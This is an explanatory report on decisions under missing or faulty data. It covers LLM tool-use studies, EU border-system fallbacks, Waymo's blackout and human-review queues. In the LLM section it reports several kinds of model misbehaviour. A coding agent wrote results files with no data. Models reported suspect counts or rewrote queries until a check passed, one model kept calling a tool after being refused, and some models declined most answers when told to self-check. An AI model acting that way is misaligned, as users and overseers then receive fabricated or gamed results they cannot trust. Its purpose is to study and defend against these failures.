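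score = −10 × log₁₀(q),

where a smaller q means stronger evidence. A score of 20 means that q is 0.01, and a score of 50 means that it is 0.00001. The model received the correct scores but described them as a general measure of confidence.

The agent usually told the user when a service was unavailable or refused access, but often said nothing when a result might be incomplete. This agrees with the experiments on artificial faults. The audit doesn't show how often tools fail, because Singh and colleagues chose cases where they already suspected a problem.

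### Checking a count without knowing the answer

A wrong count such as 2,921,148 looks normal, as does the rest of the reply, so examining the reply doesn't reveal the error. Dip and colleagues found a way to test such a count by sending more queries to the same API.

Suppose a laboratory's catalogue contains 120 tumour samples. The model asks how many of them passed quality control, and the API answers 45. The harness then sends two queries of its own. It asks for tumour samples that did not pass, and gets 75, and for all tumour samples, and gets 120. Every tumour sample either passed or didn't, so the first two counts must add up to the third:

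45 + 75 = 120.

Now suppose that the API ignores the filter for quality control. It returns 120 for samples that passed, 120 for samples that didn't, and 120 for all of them. The harness calculates

120 + 120 = 240,

which is not 120, so at least one of the counts must be wrong. The harness has detected the fault without knowing that the right answer was 45.

In general, let N(F) be the count the API returns for a filter F that combines several conditions. Let G be the same filter without one of these conditions, C. A correct API must satisfy

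N(F) + N(G and not C) = N(G).

The harness repeats the test for each condition, because the API may ignore any of them. This takes two extra queries per condition, or six for a question with three conditions.

The check assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. If 15 of the 120 tumour samples have no quality result, many databases will leave them out of both groups. A correct API might then return 45 and 60, which add up to only 105, and the harness would raise a false alarm. Dip and colleagues' version doesn't send the third query it would need to count the blanks. The totals can also change if somebody adds records between the queries.

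Checking that the totals add up doesn't catch every wrong answer. If an API matches the beginning of a word instead of the whole word, a search for "pass" might also count samples marked "passed with warnings". The API would count those samples as passes in every query, so the totals would still add up. The check also doesn't test whether the model sent the right query. If the model leaves out the quality-control filter, the API can return consistent totals for all tumour samples rather than only those that passed.

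### Warning the model or withholding the result

Once the harness detects a wrong count, it can report the error to the model or withhold the count. Dip and colleagues compared these options on 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records. The catalogue returned only totals, so the models couldn't inspect individual records, and each fault lasted for the whole run, so repeating a query returned the same answer. The table shows averages for seven open models, with results from the working catalogue in the last column.

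| What the harness does | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the count on without a check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Adds a warning if the count fails the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Adds the warning, with a prompt that allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholds a count that fails the check | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

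The warning alone made little difference, although the models' responses did reflect it. In tests with an earlier version of the check, agents had the evidence they needed but still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 when nothing was wrong, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Dip and colleagues cite research that traces this tendency to answer anyway to training and scoring methods that reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

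A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" made a large difference, but only when combined with the warning. With the prompt alone, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. With both, the share of wrong answers ranged from zero for one model to 59% for another.

A second language model could not replace the check. Dip and colleagues had one judge each result, and the harness blocked any result the judge flagged as suspect. With this setup, 70.8% of answers were wrong when the judge could not see the extra counts, compared with 6.1% when it could.

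The harness withholds a count only if it fails the same test twice. It then removes the count from the reply and tells the model to try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. It accepts a number only from a query that passed, and after two rejected answers it records "cannot be determined" itself. With this method, no more than 4% of any model's answers were wrong. When the harness left the failed count visible but did not accept it, 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these errors occurred because the model kept changing the query until one passed and then reported that count.

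Three more capable models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, had the same problem. Without a check, they gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of runs with a fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst. A warning reduced Sol's rate to 11.3% but left the other two at 53.9% and 63.2%. When the harness withheld bad counts, each model was wrong in at most 1.4% of runs. Telling the models to run the count check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but when the catalogue worked, they gave the correct count only 20.4% of the time, compared with 92.1% without the instruction. Apparently they mostly declined to answer.

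Withholding a bad count prevents a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one, and each abstention has a drawback, as with the bank's referrals. If a quarter of runs had a fault, the unprotected models would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those wrong. With withholding, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong. Withholding also discards some correct answers. Most of these probably come from a fault in which the catalogue mishandled the word "not", so the model's count was right and only the harness's own query went wrong.

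Dip and colleagues tried to recover the right count by having the harness recalculate it another way. This worked well on the faults they had designed it for, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. They then created six new faults and ran the harness without a language model on 216 questions. The repair method returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified. Withholding answers instead returned 53 wrong counts, all from faults that the check couldn't detect. A wrong answer labelled "verified" seems worse than no answer, because it discourages people from checking further.

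In a test on real services, the researchers gave the seven open models documentation for nine of the public APIs, with one filter name slightly wrong. The full protection system cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from a simple check, in which the harness compared the filter names in each request with the API's published list before sending it. If a name wasn't on the list, the harness returned an error instead, so the model could correct its request. Models handle explicit errors like this much better than silent failures.

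Comparing names doesn't detect a bad value under a valid name. One API ignored dates in the wrong format, and every answer that used this check was still wrong. Changing the date and checking whether the count changed reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct, and the models abstained in nearly all the other runs.

### How the error reaches the model

An explicit error helps only if the model responds to it correctly. It should try again after a brief network failure, add a missing value when the message names one, and stop and tell the user when access is refused. Woo and colleagues tested whether these choices depend on where the error message appears in the conversation. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size).

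When the error stayed in the tool's reply, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time, and one never did. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's earlier message. After this change, those five models chose the right action for temporary and correctable errors almost every time.

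But the change had a serious side effect in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling the tool after a refusal that retrying could not change. It stopped in none of 60 cases, even with "Do not call any tool again." added to the note. When the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note after it as a new user message, the model stopped in 59 of 60. A much larger Llama model stopped in 95% of cases with the original error, 2% when the failed call was missing, and 100% when the call was kept and the note followed as a new message. A harness that deletes failed calls from the conversation can therefore remove information that some models need to stop.

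Woo and colleagues built the safer version into the software that runs the models, with a sentence of advice for each type of error, and tested it on other researchers' tasks. On the ToolMaze benchmark, the success rate after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. There was no measurable change on Kraishan's tasks.

The software had to infer each error's type from its wording, and gave the correct advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze. For most of the rest it gave no advice, and for 3.9% the advice was wrong. A version that knew the exact type of every fault did better by 16.8 points for smaller models and 18.5 for larger ones, even though it placed the advice where it had seemed less effective. A tool's developer usually knows why a call failed, so a precise status code is likely to help more than rewording the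 error message later.

In a small test with a coding agent, two models each had six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. Without the new software, the agent wrote a file of results in five of the 12 runs, although it had received no data. With the software, it reported the refusal in all 12 and wrote no results. Twelve runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent may not report honestly even after a clear refusal.

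### From answers to categories

These studies asked models for facts or actions, whereas a bank would ask for a category, so the effect of missing data could be larger or smaller. Suppose a bank's model separates businesses with revenue above $40,000 from the rest. The agent that found $32,000 instead of $48,750 would choose the wrong category. If the cutoff were $25,000, it would choose the right one, and nobody would notice that half of the data was missing. The share of wrong categories may therefore be lower than the share of wrong totals, but mistakes will cluster among businesses near the cutoff.

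A category is also harder to check than a number. The monitor could search the tools' output for the figure 32,000, but the word "release" doesn't appear in any database, so the harness would have to check the evidence before the model uses it. For example, it could compare the number of rows it received with the source's reported total, as with other data feeds, and withhold the result if they differ.

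Dip and colleagues' test, with its "cannot be determined" answer, comes closest of these to giving a classifier a label for insufficient information. Their results suggest that the prompt should offer the label and that the harness should also be able to assign it. A bank that relied only on the model to choose the label could get very different results after switching models.

Most of the models were small or mid-sized. The GPT-5.6 results suggest that greater ability doesn't solve the problem, but they come from one family. Most of those runs took place on the internal systems of Genentech, a biotechnology company whose policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs. Speed is also an obstacle to using this method for payments. On runs with a fault, the open models took an average of 9.2 seconds without protection and 18.9 seconds with it, while Trustly's example allowed 300 milliseconds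 for the whole response. Language models with tools are better suited to slower work, such as sorting insurance claims or preparing cases for a reviewer.

A company considering this could run its own test on old cases whose correct category it knows. For each case, it would give the model the complete lookup result, then a shortened one, an empty one and an explicit error, and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer. It should count that answer as correct only when the remaining evidence doesn't settle the case. Otherwise, a model that always gave it would get a perfect score whenever a tool failed.

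## How do border officers decide when their systems are down?

An officer at passport control sorts each traveller into one of three categories: admit, refuse, or take aside for further checks. The evidence comes from the travel document, the traveller's face, replies from several databases and a short interview. As with the bank's payment screen, people are waiting for the decision, and an outage usually removes only part of the evidence.

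| What fails | What the officer can't find out | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Passport reader | Whether the chip agrees with the printed page | The printed page, and searches by typing in the number |
| Face or fingerprint scanner | Whether this is the person in the file, beyond what the eye can judge | The passport photo and the databases |
| Record of past crossings | How long the traveller has already stayed, and whether another country refused her | Old stamps, tickets and questions |
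| Watch list | Whether the police want her, or whether somebody reported the passport stolen | Examining the document, and questions |
| Automatic gates | Nothing, if the databases still reply | Everything, but more slowly |

Unlike a payment screen, whose designers fixed its inputs in advance, a border officer can seek other evidence when a system fails. If the record of past crossings is unavailable, the officer can look for old stamps, ask where the traveller has been, and request a hotel bill or boarding pass. The fault that made the record unavailable can't have damaged these. But they are weaker evidence than a record from a working database, because the traveller chooses which papers to show.

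### The Entry/Exit System's fallback

The rules for the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) set out what border officers must do when it fails. The Council of the EU's *How the entry/exit system works* explains that the system records each entry and exit of non-EU nationals who visit the Schengen area for short stays. The area consists of every EU country except Cyprus and Ireland, plus Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The rollout began on 12 October 2025, and the system has been fully operational since 10 April 2026. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, it stores a facial image, fingerprints and passport details, and officers no longer have to stamp passports.

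*Entry and Use of Data by Competent Authorities* (2017), a chapter of the regulation that created the EES, sets out the fallback procedure. If the central system can't accept a traveller's data, the data goes into temporary storage in the national interface, which connects a country's border computers to the central system. If that isn't possible, officers store the data locally in electronic form, and each country must have the equipment at every crossing point to do this at any time. If local storage also fails, officers record the details by hand, without a face scan or fingerprints, and stamp the passport. In every case, the data must go into the central system as soon as possible.

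Countries must also tell the European Commission when they have had to stamp passports. The EU's data protection supervisor discussed the rules for these reports in *Comments on detailed rules regarding the stamping of travel documents* (2021). ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, has a similar plan, and a decision published on EUR-Lex contains model measures for border posts that can't reach ETIAS data.

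The EES must afterwards show that a record came from the fallback procedure and that a handwritten file has no biometric data (the face and fingerprints). An officer who opens the file months later can therefore tell that nobody checked the traveller's fingerprints. Officers collect the missing biometrics the next time the traveller crosses. These labels work like the missingness indicator in a prediction model, and they are better than most because they also record the cause.

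The procedure mainly helps with later decisions, by ensuring that crossings recorded during an outage eventually reach the database. It doesn't show the officer on duty what the database already contains. Suppose officers in Athens refuse a man entry in the morning and he flies to Rome in the afternoon, when the central system is down. The officer in Rome can store the man's details locally but can't see the refusal. The regulation still requires the ordinary border checks, so the officer has to rely on the passport, any databases that still work, and the interview.

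Entering data late can also cause mistakes. If a traveller leaves on Friday and returns on Sunday, but the border post uploads Friday's exits on Monday, the database shows on Sunday that she never left. Officers may also mistype passport numbers when copying handwritten records. *Entry and Use of Data by Competent Authorities* requires officers to create a new file for anybody without an earlier registration, so a traveller whose file doesn't turn up in a search could end up with two files.

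### Turning off the biometrics

Officers sometimes stop using working equipment because the queue has grown too long. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2025) temporarily allowed this during the rollout, within limits that became stricter over time.

| Period | What a country could suspend at a crossing point | Permitted reasons | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
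| 12 October 2025 to early April 2026 | The biometrics or the whole system | A failure that seriously disrupted the EES, or exceptional traffic that made waits excessive | The shortest period possible |
| 10 April to 6 September 2026 | Only the biometrics | Exceptional traffic that made waits excessive | Six hours |
| Since 6 September 2026 | Nothing under these rules | None | None |

In the first two periods, the country had to notify the Commission and eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, within six hours of starting a suspension. The second period was originally 90 days, but was automatically extended by 60 days if fewer than 80% of the files from the rollout contained biometric data. The power lasted until September, so more than a fifth of those files evidently had none.

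A rough calculation shows why airports wanted this power. A Croatian police official quoted in Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports* said a check with a mobile device took about 70 seconds. If 1,000 first-time visitors arrive together and ten officers are on duty, each officer checks 100 people, which takes nearly two hours. If the scans take 30 of the 70 seconds, skipping them saves 50 minutes. Faulty equipment can make the wait much longer. A travel reporter quoted in Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* said some kiosks took up to five minutes to read a passport.

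Lisbon, Porto and Faro airports used this power from the morning until the afternoon of 11 April 2026, the day after the full launch. Biometric Update describes this first as a pause in collecting biometrics and then as halting the EES. According to Emerging Europe's *Border line*, officers "switched off" the system. The difference matters because the rules by then allowed only a pause in biometrics, which still leaves a record of each crossing, whereas switching off the whole system leaves none.

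Lisbon airport had earlier gone much further. Euro Prospects' *Inside the EU's New Border System That Answers to No One* reports that it suspended the EES completely for three months over the winter, after queues of more than seven hours, and went back to stamping passports by hand. The rollout rules permitted a full suspension, but three months is hard to reconcile with "the shortest period possible".

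By summer, suspensions of the EES were common. *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in August that authorities were switching the system off when too many travellers arrived. According to Antena 3's *Se anunță cozi uriașe la frontierele UE*, some airports did so every time they were overwhelmed, although the rules allowed this only in exceptional circumstances.

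On 6 July, Anadolu Agency quoted Commission spokesman Markus Lammert as saying that "there will still always have to be a check", even during a suspension (Pala, 2026). He said that the suspension covered only the face and fingerprint scans that travellers give when they first register. Officers still had to examine the passport and record the crossing.

### What a suspension gives up

Biometrics can reveal that one person is using two identities, which a passport check may miss because each passport can be in order. The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks* describes a case in Romania where scans showed that two sets of documents belonged to the same traveller. Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* reports that daily fingerprint searches of EU databases rose from about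 17,000 to about 87,000.

The average risk of a short pause is small. Lammert said the EES had helped to identify more than 1,000 people who presented a security risk, and the system had screened about 110 million travellers by July, or about one such person in every 110,000. If a border post pauses the scans for six hours while 3,000 people arrive, the chance of missing someone like this is about 3%, even if all 1,000 were identified only through biometrics.

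This figure assumes that the same people arrive whether or not the scans are running. But if an airport regularly suspends the scans on crowded summer mornings, someone with a false identity can choose to arrive then. A predictable fallback is therefore riskier than a rare one, as with any check that lets people through when it fails.

Officers could also narrow the check instead of dropping it. Suppose they have some reason to doubt 100 of the 1,000 visitors, based on the passport, the interview or an earlier refusal. Scanning only those 100 would add five minutes to the wait, compared with 50 minutes for scanning everyone. The bank did something similar when it used the behaviour flag to choose which payments to refer. The suspension rules don't include this option, because a partial suspension removes biometric registration for everyone at the crossing point.

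According to Biometric Update's *EU defends biometric EES rules as border delays and exemptions fuel confusion*, Greece announced in April that it would stop EES checks over the summer for British tourists, who bring in a large share of its tourism income. This shortened queues, but a British passport doesn't show that its holder is the person in the photo or has days left in their permitted stay.

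Suspending the scans also postpones work. A visitor who isn't scanned in July has to be scanned on her next trip, and if that is also in a busy week, the officers may skip the scans again. If an airport suspends the scans whenever it is crowded, its officers therefore keep seeing returning visitors who take as long to process as new ones.

### The position since 6 September 2026

The formal power to suspend biometrics because of queues ended on 6 September. The fallback procedure for technical failures still applies, but it doesn't cover long queues. Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland had asked in a joint letter to keep the power. The Commission had previously said that blanket exemptions and longer suspensions had no legal basis.

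Officers' actual practice is less clear. Just before the deadline, LBC's *Fears of renewed queues for travellers as border-check flexibility rules* reported that there was no official extension, but that several sources said some countries wouldn't enforce the biometric checks. On 14 September, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reported that officials had informally allowed nine countries to keep suspending biometrics with no end date. Officers in those countries still had to create files and record crossings. The Commission declined to comment.

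The informal permission evidently didn't end the queues. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES* reports that a group of more than 80 tourism organisations complained of long queues at many airports since September. On 26 November the group was still asking the EU to restore the power, according to Diário de Notícias' *Turismo pede nova suspensão da recolha de dados biométricos nas fronteiras*. The organisations blame staff and equipment shortages and the unreliability of the EES.

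Some crossings had never started the scans. Before the deadline, the French authorities' software was not working at Dover, the Eurotunnel terminal or St Pancras station in London. The head of the Channel Tunnel's operator blamed unstable EU software, according to Biometric Update's *Getlink says unstable EU software could delay biometric border checks*.

An informal arrangement is also harder to monitor. The duty to notify the Commission within six hours was part of the power that has lapsed, so a suspension today may leave no central record of when or why it began, or how many travellers it affected.

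### How a missing exit becomes an overstay

British visitors, like most others from outside the EU, may spend no more than 90 days in the Schengen area in any 180-day period. The EES calculates the total from its records of entries and exits. Suppose a woman arrives on 1 March and leaves on 10 March, but the exit never reaches the database. From 30 May, her 91st day according to the records, the system counts her as an overstayer, although she left more than eleven weeks earlier. If she returns on 1 July, the records show a stay of 123 days instead of ten.

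A missing exit record doesn't look wrong on the day of the failure, because visitors who are still on holiday don't have one either. The false overstay appears months later, probably in another country, to an officer who has no way of knowing what happened at the first airport.

Missing exit records were inevitable during the rollout, because by the 90th day each country had to register only 35% of its border crossings. If every crossing had had an independent 35% chance of being registered, 65 of every 100 visitors with a recorded entry would have had no recorded exit. The true share was probably lower, because many people enter and leave through the same airport, but a list of apparent overstayers would still have been mostly wrong.

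The EU's rules therefore required the authorities to ignore the automatic count of days and the automatic list of overstayers until the rollout ended. Officers had to keep stamping every passport, and the rules specified which source to trust when the stamps and the database disagreed.

| What the officer finds | What prevails |
|---|---|
| A stamp, but no relevant EES data | The stamp |
| EES data, but no stamp | The EES data |
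| A conflict, and the file contains biometrics | The EES data |
| A conflict, and the file has no biometrics | The officer decides case by case |

Few classifiers have a rule like this for conflicts between sources. The rule gives more weight to files with biometrics, presumably because a scan ties the file to a person and not only to a passport. But a scan doesn't prove that the file is complete. If a passport has an exit stamp but the biometric file has no exit, an officer could call that a conflict and follow the database, or call it a lack of relevant data and follow the stamp. The rules limit the harm by forbidding decisions against a person based solely on the absence of an entry or exit from the EES.

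Officers may not always have followed these rules. The Spanish Eye's *Brit wrongly banned from the EU due to entry exit system glitch* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that officers at Faro airport stopped Michelle O'Gorman as she was leaving Portugal on 28 March and told her that she had overstayed. She said she had spent only 61 days in the Schengen area and had the stamps to prove it, but that the officers refused to listen and classified her as an overstayer. The rollout rules still applied then. This is her account, and the exact fault isn't known, but if the officers relied on the automatic count, they used a figure that they should have disregarded under the rules.

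### Proving that you left

If a traveller has neither a stamp nor an EES file, the rollout rules let the authorities presume that she doesn't meet the conditions for her stay. She can overturn this presumption "by any means" with credible evidence, such as transport tickets or proof that she was somewhere else. The permanent version of this rule is Article 12 of the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's general law on border checks, but that article was not in force during the rollout.

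After accepting the evidence, officers had to correct the database as far as possible under the rollout rules, for example by adding the missing exit. The permanent regulation also has an article on the data to add after a traveller rebuts the presumption, according to the list of articles in Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). This is a good model for a classifier, because correcting one decision without correcting the data lets the same error happen again. If a bank's reviewer clears a customer whose name resembles an entry on the watch list, the program should store that result for her next payment.

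The burden of proof is on the traveller, and the EES has made it harder to meet. A passport stamp gave her a second copy of the record. Now that stamping has ended, a visitor who loses her boarding pass may have no evidence that she left if the system has no record of her exit.

*Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)*, published by the Marechaussee, the Dutch border police, explains how to correct a record. The problems it lists include missing entries and exits, and duplicate files for one person. Either can produce a wrong count of the days a visitor has left. For example, if an entry is in one file and the exit is in another, the first file shows a visitor who never left. The police ask travellers to send a copy of their passport with boarding passes, tickets or other evidence of their movements. A reply may take 45 days, and the police may not be able to correct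 the data immediately because some EES functions aren't available yet. In the meantime, a frequent visitor could be flagged again for the same false overstay.

No published figure shows how often travellers are flagged as overstayers because their exit wasn't recorded. The Connexion's *EU Entry-Exit System flags 4,000 Schengen overstayers* reported the Commission's count from the rollout, when many departures went unrecorded and the authorities were supposed to ignore the automatic list of overstayers. Biometric Update reported that by July officers had refused entry to 43,728 people, including 8,739 who would have overstayed. These totals don't separate real overstays from missing exit records.

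Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If half of the 110 million screenings were exits, and one exit in 1,000 went unrecorded, 55,000 people would appear never to have left, more than six times the number refused for overstaying.

Until 2031, the EU requires authorities that consult entry and exit records from the rollout to take into account that the records may be incomplete. Staff of Frontex, the EU's border agency, may not use them for risk analysis, because the gaps could make the results misleading. A bank that leaves records from an outage out of its training data does so for the same reason.

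### The wrong twin

In May 2026, border police at Cluj-Napoca airport in Romania stopped a British woman who was flying home. According to the EES, she had entered the Schengen area through Amsterdam in April and never left. She told them she hadn't been to Amsterdam but her identical twin had. The officers suspected her of lending her passport to her sister and questioned her for about 15 minutes, but eventually let her board. Romania Insider's *EU's Entry-Exit border control platform mistakenly identifies two identical twin sisters* bases its account on a report by Politico, where the woman works.

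Two failures probably combined here. Niovi Vavoula, a professor at the University of Luxembourg who has advised lawmakers on the EES, thinks the sister's exit was recorded incorrectly in Amsterdam. Világgazdaság's *Totális bukás az EU új határellenőrzési rendszere* (2026) reports that the trip took place on 12 April, two days after the full launch. The officers in Cluj then appear to have attached the sister's record to the wrong woman based on her face.

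The women had the same face, surname, date of birth and nationality. The match must have looked convincing, because two strangers would almost never share all four, but identical twins usually do. Once the officers knew about the sister, those details couldn't show which twin was in front of them. The women's first names, passports and fingerprints were different, and any of these could have told them apart. The EES rules don't allow officers to identify a traveller by her face alone.

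Vavoula attributes the mistake to anchoring bias, the tendency to rely on the first piece of evidence and give too little weight to what follows. The interview produced the correct explanation within minutes, but the officers fitted it to the conclusion they had already reached and treated the twin as a possible accomplice. A question is useful only if the answer can change the decision. Comparing her fingerprints with the file would have taken less time than questioning her.

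Romania's border police later said that the EES had worked correctly and that staff hadn't followed every procedure. They corrected the data and gave the officers more training. Their statement is compatible with Vavoula's view if it refers only to the equipment in Cluj, which could work correctly and still return a record with a missing exit from the Netherlands. The Commission said that member states are responsible for the accuracy of their data and that travellers can ask for corrections.

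A language model that screens payments could make the same mistake. Suppose its search returns a watch-list entry with the customer's name, date of birth and nationality. Before it holds the money, the model should check a detail that would differ if the customer and the listed person were two different people, such as a passport number.

### What "manual processing" means

Border systems also fail outside the EES. In October 2026, a US Customs and Border Protection system outage delayed international arrivals at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, the Bulgarian news site Fakti reported. In the same month, the automatic passport gates at Auckland and Christchurch in New Zealand failed intermittently. Officers processed travellers manually until the gates were repaired, and the customs service sent extra staff, according to the Otago Daily Times. When the German federal police's computers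 failed nationwide, officers also worked manually. TRT World reported two-hour waits, with some passengers kept on their planes.

These reports describe the queues in some detail but don't explain which checks the officers could still make. "Manually" can mean that an officer types passport numbers into a working watch list because the gate is broken, or that the officer has no database and can only examine the document, compare the photo with the traveller and ask questions. Travellers wait longer in both cases, but someone using a well-made passport reported stolen last week could get through only in the second.

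The difference also matters once the watch list is back. A border force can then check these travellers, as the bank can with its unsearched payments, but if officers recorded only "processed manually", it won't know whom to search for.

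## What limits the people who take over?

During the watch-list outage, the bank's cheapest policy sends 1,070 flagged payments an hour to its reviewers. Suppose the bank has 20 reviewers and each takes six minutes to check a payment. Together they can check 200 an hour, so the queue grows by 870 an hour. After three hours, 2,610 payments are waiting, which would take the reviewers about 13 hours to clear even if no more arrived.

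*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, states the condition for avoiding this. If V cases arrive in a period, each needs L of a reviewer's time, and the reviewers have C available, they can check every case properly only if

V × L ≤ C.

An hour of the outage gives the reviewers 1,070 payments to check. At six minutes each, that is 107 hours of work, and the reviewers have 20 hours. They can check about 19% of the payments properly, or spend about 67 seconds on each one and miss more of the bad ones.

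A monthly average hides this problem. If the list fails for three hours a month, the bank refers 3,210 payments that month, an average of about 4.5 an hour, so one reviewer who can check ten an hour seems more than enough. Ordinary hard cases arrive spread out because each is hard for its own reason. But in an outage, a single fault makes a thousand payments an hour uncertain while the automatic check is unavailable.

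When the list comes back, the bank's program can search for the held payments itself. With room for 2,000 extra searches an hour, it would clear all 2,610 in about 80 minutes. A hospital whose triage model fails cannot clear its backlog automatically if nurses must examine each patient.

### Deciding what happens to the overflow

The bank needs a default for payments that nobody has time to review. The outage costs about 6,800 an hour if the bank blocks them and about 9,300 if it releases them. Blocking every flagged payment without review costs 6,950 an hour, so in this example the choice of default matters far more than the 200 reviews.

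The default also determines which payments the reviewers should see first. Suppose the bank can rank flagged payments more finely, for instance by how long the customer has known the payee. With the same costs as before, reviewing a payment with risk p saves

5(1 − p) − 4 if the bank would otherwise block it
100p − 4 if the bank would otherwise release it.

If payments are blocked by default, reviewers mostly help by releasing honest ones, so they should start with the least risky. A review saves 0.75 at 5% risk but only 0.25 at 15%. If payments are released by default, reviewers should start with the riskiest, because a review saves 1 at 5% risk and 11 at 15%. Patients are different because waiting can harm the sickest most, so reviewers should usually start with those at highest risk.

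The default should include a time limit. Without one, a payment at the back of the queue stays on hold for 13 hours, and the bank has in effect blocked it without deciding to.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

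Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later.

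Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes the 70 as the number working at any given time. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the surge, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

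Waymo's filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. If only 829 robotaxis were in the area, some stopped more than once, and KQED and SFCTA are wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour, as well as stops at dark traffic lights. In more than 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the others, a little over 60.

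Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, so the fallback mostly worked. The human check on top of it was the weak part. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

The order of the replies may have mattered as well as their number. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require freeing particular cars first. A remote worker who answers requests one at a time might tell a car to proceed when another Waymo is stopped in front of it.

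Hundreds of cars were sending people much the same request. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. One decision about the blackout can replace many decisions about single junctions. This seems better than hiring more people when one fault causes the surge. Similarly, while the list is unavailable, a bank manager could make a single decision to let the program release small flagged payments to payees the customer has paid before.

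Such a decision needs to come early. Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic lights going dark and the surge in requests. Its new alert counts requests, so it would presumably have gone off only near the end of that period. An alert based on the number of dark lights could have gone off sooner.

Some critics also want more spare capacity. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. A California law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

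### Referring fewer cases as the queue grows

The bank's referral rule treats a review as costing 4, however many payments are waiting. Suppose each hour a payment waits adds 0.1 to that cost. Blocking a flagged payment costs about 0.6 more than reviewing it immediately, so a referral is worthwhile only if the wait is under about six hours. The queue reaches a six-hour wait, about 1,250 payments, in less than an hour and a half. After that, the bank should block new flagged payments until the queue gets shorter.

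Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out a general version of this rule for a language model that can pass questions to human experts. The system refers a question if

cost of an error × chance that the model is wrong > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a question in about one round out of three. If no more questions are coming and none are waiting, the system should refer any answer with less than a 69% chance of being right. With five questions already waiting, a new one adds about 16 rounds of waiting, a penalty of 0.48, and the threshold falls to 27%. If more questions are coming, the thresholds are lower still, because every referral also delays later ones.

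The system must also estimate how often the model is right at each confidence level. The researchers had the model answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by the share of answers that agreed. The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If answers at one confidence level do well by luck in the first few reviews, a simple learning method stops referring those questions and never gets the feedback that would correct its estimate. The researchers' method avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy still consistent with the evidence. It therefore refers more questions at first, though fewer when the queue is long.

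They tested it in simulations of 100,000 rounds, using two sets of maths questions and one of medical questions. They measured the extra cost compared with a policy that knew the model's accuracy from the start. On the maths questions, treating the agreement score as the chance of being right did about as well as the basic learning method. On the medical questions, this shortcut had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best learning method. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of the two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

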